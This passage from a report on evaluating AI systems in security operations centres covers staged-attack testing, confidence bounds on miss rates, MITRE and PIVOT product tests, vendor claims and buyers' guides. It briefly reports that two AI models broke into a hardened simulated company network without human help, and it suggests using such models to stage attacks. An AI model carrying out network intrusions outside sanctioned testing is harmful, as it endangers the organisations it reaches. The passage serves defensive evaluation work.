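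Repeating the full test after every update would be too expensive. A SOC could instead keep the staged attacks from earlier tests, together with the surrounding logs that an agent would search, and run the old and new versions on them. Only the attacks that one version gets right and the other gets wrong matter for the comparison. If the update made no real difference, each of these is equally likely to favour either version, so five out of five favouring the old version would happen by chance only once in 32 times. The SOC has to keep the attacks private and replace some of them regularly, or the vendor may end up tuning the system to them.

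Testing the system with new staged attacks at a steady rate would detect gradual changes in its performance. Ten attacks a month add up to 120 a year, and if the system catches them all, its miss rate is below 2.5% with 95% confidence.

Attackers change too. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network without human help, although the UK's AI Security Institute had not planted a route in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. A system that passed a test against last year's red team may not have faced attackers like these models.

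### What official guidance and product tests ask for

NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Comments closed in January 2026, and NIST held working sessions on the text in April and May. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the comments as under review and now uses "super intelligence" where the draft has "artificial intelligence".

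According to National Law Review's summary, the draft advises organisations to assign a human owner for an AI system's actions, define who approves AI-assisted defensive actions, and have people review AI-generated risk content before making decisions. It also suggests AI-assisted red teaming. These measures establish who is responsible, but an organisation still has to decide how many attacks to stage and how many missed attacks to accept.

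The best-known independent product test is MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations, in which the US non-profit MITRE tests security products by imitating known attackers. The 2025 round imitated a criminal group, Scattered Spider, and a Chinese state espionage group, Mustang Panda. MITRE (2025) lists eleven participating vendors and does not rank them.

CrowdStrike (2025) announced 100% detection, 100% protection and zero false positives in that round. The round imitated two attack campaigns, each with many steps, so the result covers more than two events. But one team carried out the steps on one network, and detecting two out of two campaigns supports a recall of at least 22%.

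MITRE's tests for false alarms are small as well. According to Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024*, the 2024 round used 20 harmless actions in one phase and 30 in the other. A product that raised no alarm on any of the 50 could still have a false positive rate of almost 6%. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* describes a separate false-positive test in 2025, in which three products blocked harmless activity. MITRE also dropped one of that round's tests because it was too hard to tell legitimate administration from the attack. Dropping it was reasonable for a public comparison, but a triage system has to make that distinction.

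CyberScoop reports that in the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations, vendors had a day to reconfigure their products after the first detection test. Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* adds that the products were then retested. A retest score measures how well a vendor can adjust to an attack it has just seen, so the first score is the better guide to how well a product will detect new attacks.

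*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that participation has also fallen, from 30 vendors in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, when Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew. It describes PIVOT, a new British programme in which the testing company SE Labs imitates known attack groups and records whether a product detected the attack, stopped it early, or let it spread. Analysts from Gartner and Forrester can examine the evidence, and SE Labs expects to publish results in January 2027.

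These programmes cover part of test 6, since people stage realistic attacks against complete products. They leave out the customer's own network and the alerts its analysts would see. MITRE's false-alarm test is also far too small to show how a product would handle thousands of routine alerts a day.

### What buyers' guides ask for

Most of the buyers' guides come from companies that sell these systems. Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs, worked with two former Gartner analysts, Rochford and Bhajanka, on *The Hype-Free CISO's Guide to Testing an AI SOC Solution*. According to SC Media's *Guide helps organizations evaluate AI in security operations centers* (2026), the guide recommends that buyers check whether verdicts are reliable in their own environment, whether the system withstands attackers, and whether it adapts to change. It also recommends that people control critical actions.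 This is close to tests 4 and 6, but the SC Media article mentions no simple baseline, staged attacks or minimum number of attacks.

Prophet Security's *How to Run a Proof of Value (POV) for AI SOC Analysts* recommends a trial on real data with side-by-side comparisons. A trial of a few weeks may contain hardly any real attacks, so unless the testers stage some, a system that dismisses every alert would look excellent. Prophet Security's *How to Evaluate an Agentic SOC Platform* lists ten areas to check, from investigation quality to time to value, but does not list resistance to attackers or consistency between runs as separate areas.

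The advice from Security Arsenal, a security company, comes closest to matching a system's authority to the evidence for trusting it. It recommends measuring the SOC's current performance before buying anything, starting with reversible tasks, and allowing an agent to isolate machines or disable accounts only after at least 90 days of measured accuracy. By the calculation above, 90 days without a wrongful isolation is useful evidence, but it is a much weaker test for missed attacks. A SOC with one real attack a week would see about 13 in that time, and a system that misses 21% of attacks could still catch all 13.

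### Cost, private data and scarce attacks

If each staged attack takes a tester half a day, 300 of them take 150 working days. Running the system silently for 90 days on 4,330 alerts a day would cost about $43,000 at AIDA's 11 cents per alert. Large SOCs can afford this testing more easily than small ones, but a small SOC can accept a weaker claim. Showing that the miss rate is below 5% takes 59 attacks, and that bound may be enough if most alerts currently go unread. AI models that can attack a network unaided could also make staging cheaper, although 300 attacks by one model may be so similar that they count as far fewer.

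Logs contain personal and confidential data, so a SOC can rarely publish its test cases. But Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, released a dataset of investigations from production environments, including the analysts' steps and the tool outputs. When data can't be released, outside experts could inspect the evidence on site, much as the Gartner and Forrester analysts do for PIVOT, and publish only the counts.

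Real attacks are too rare for a single SOC to collect hundreds, and staged attacks are limited by what the red team can think of. If twenty SOCs using the same product pooled their results from 15 attacks each, they would have 300. The bound on the miss rate would apply to the average SOC. If the system missed 20% of attacks at one of the twenty and none at the others, the average miss rate would be 1%, and the SOC with the problem could not detect it from the pooled figure.
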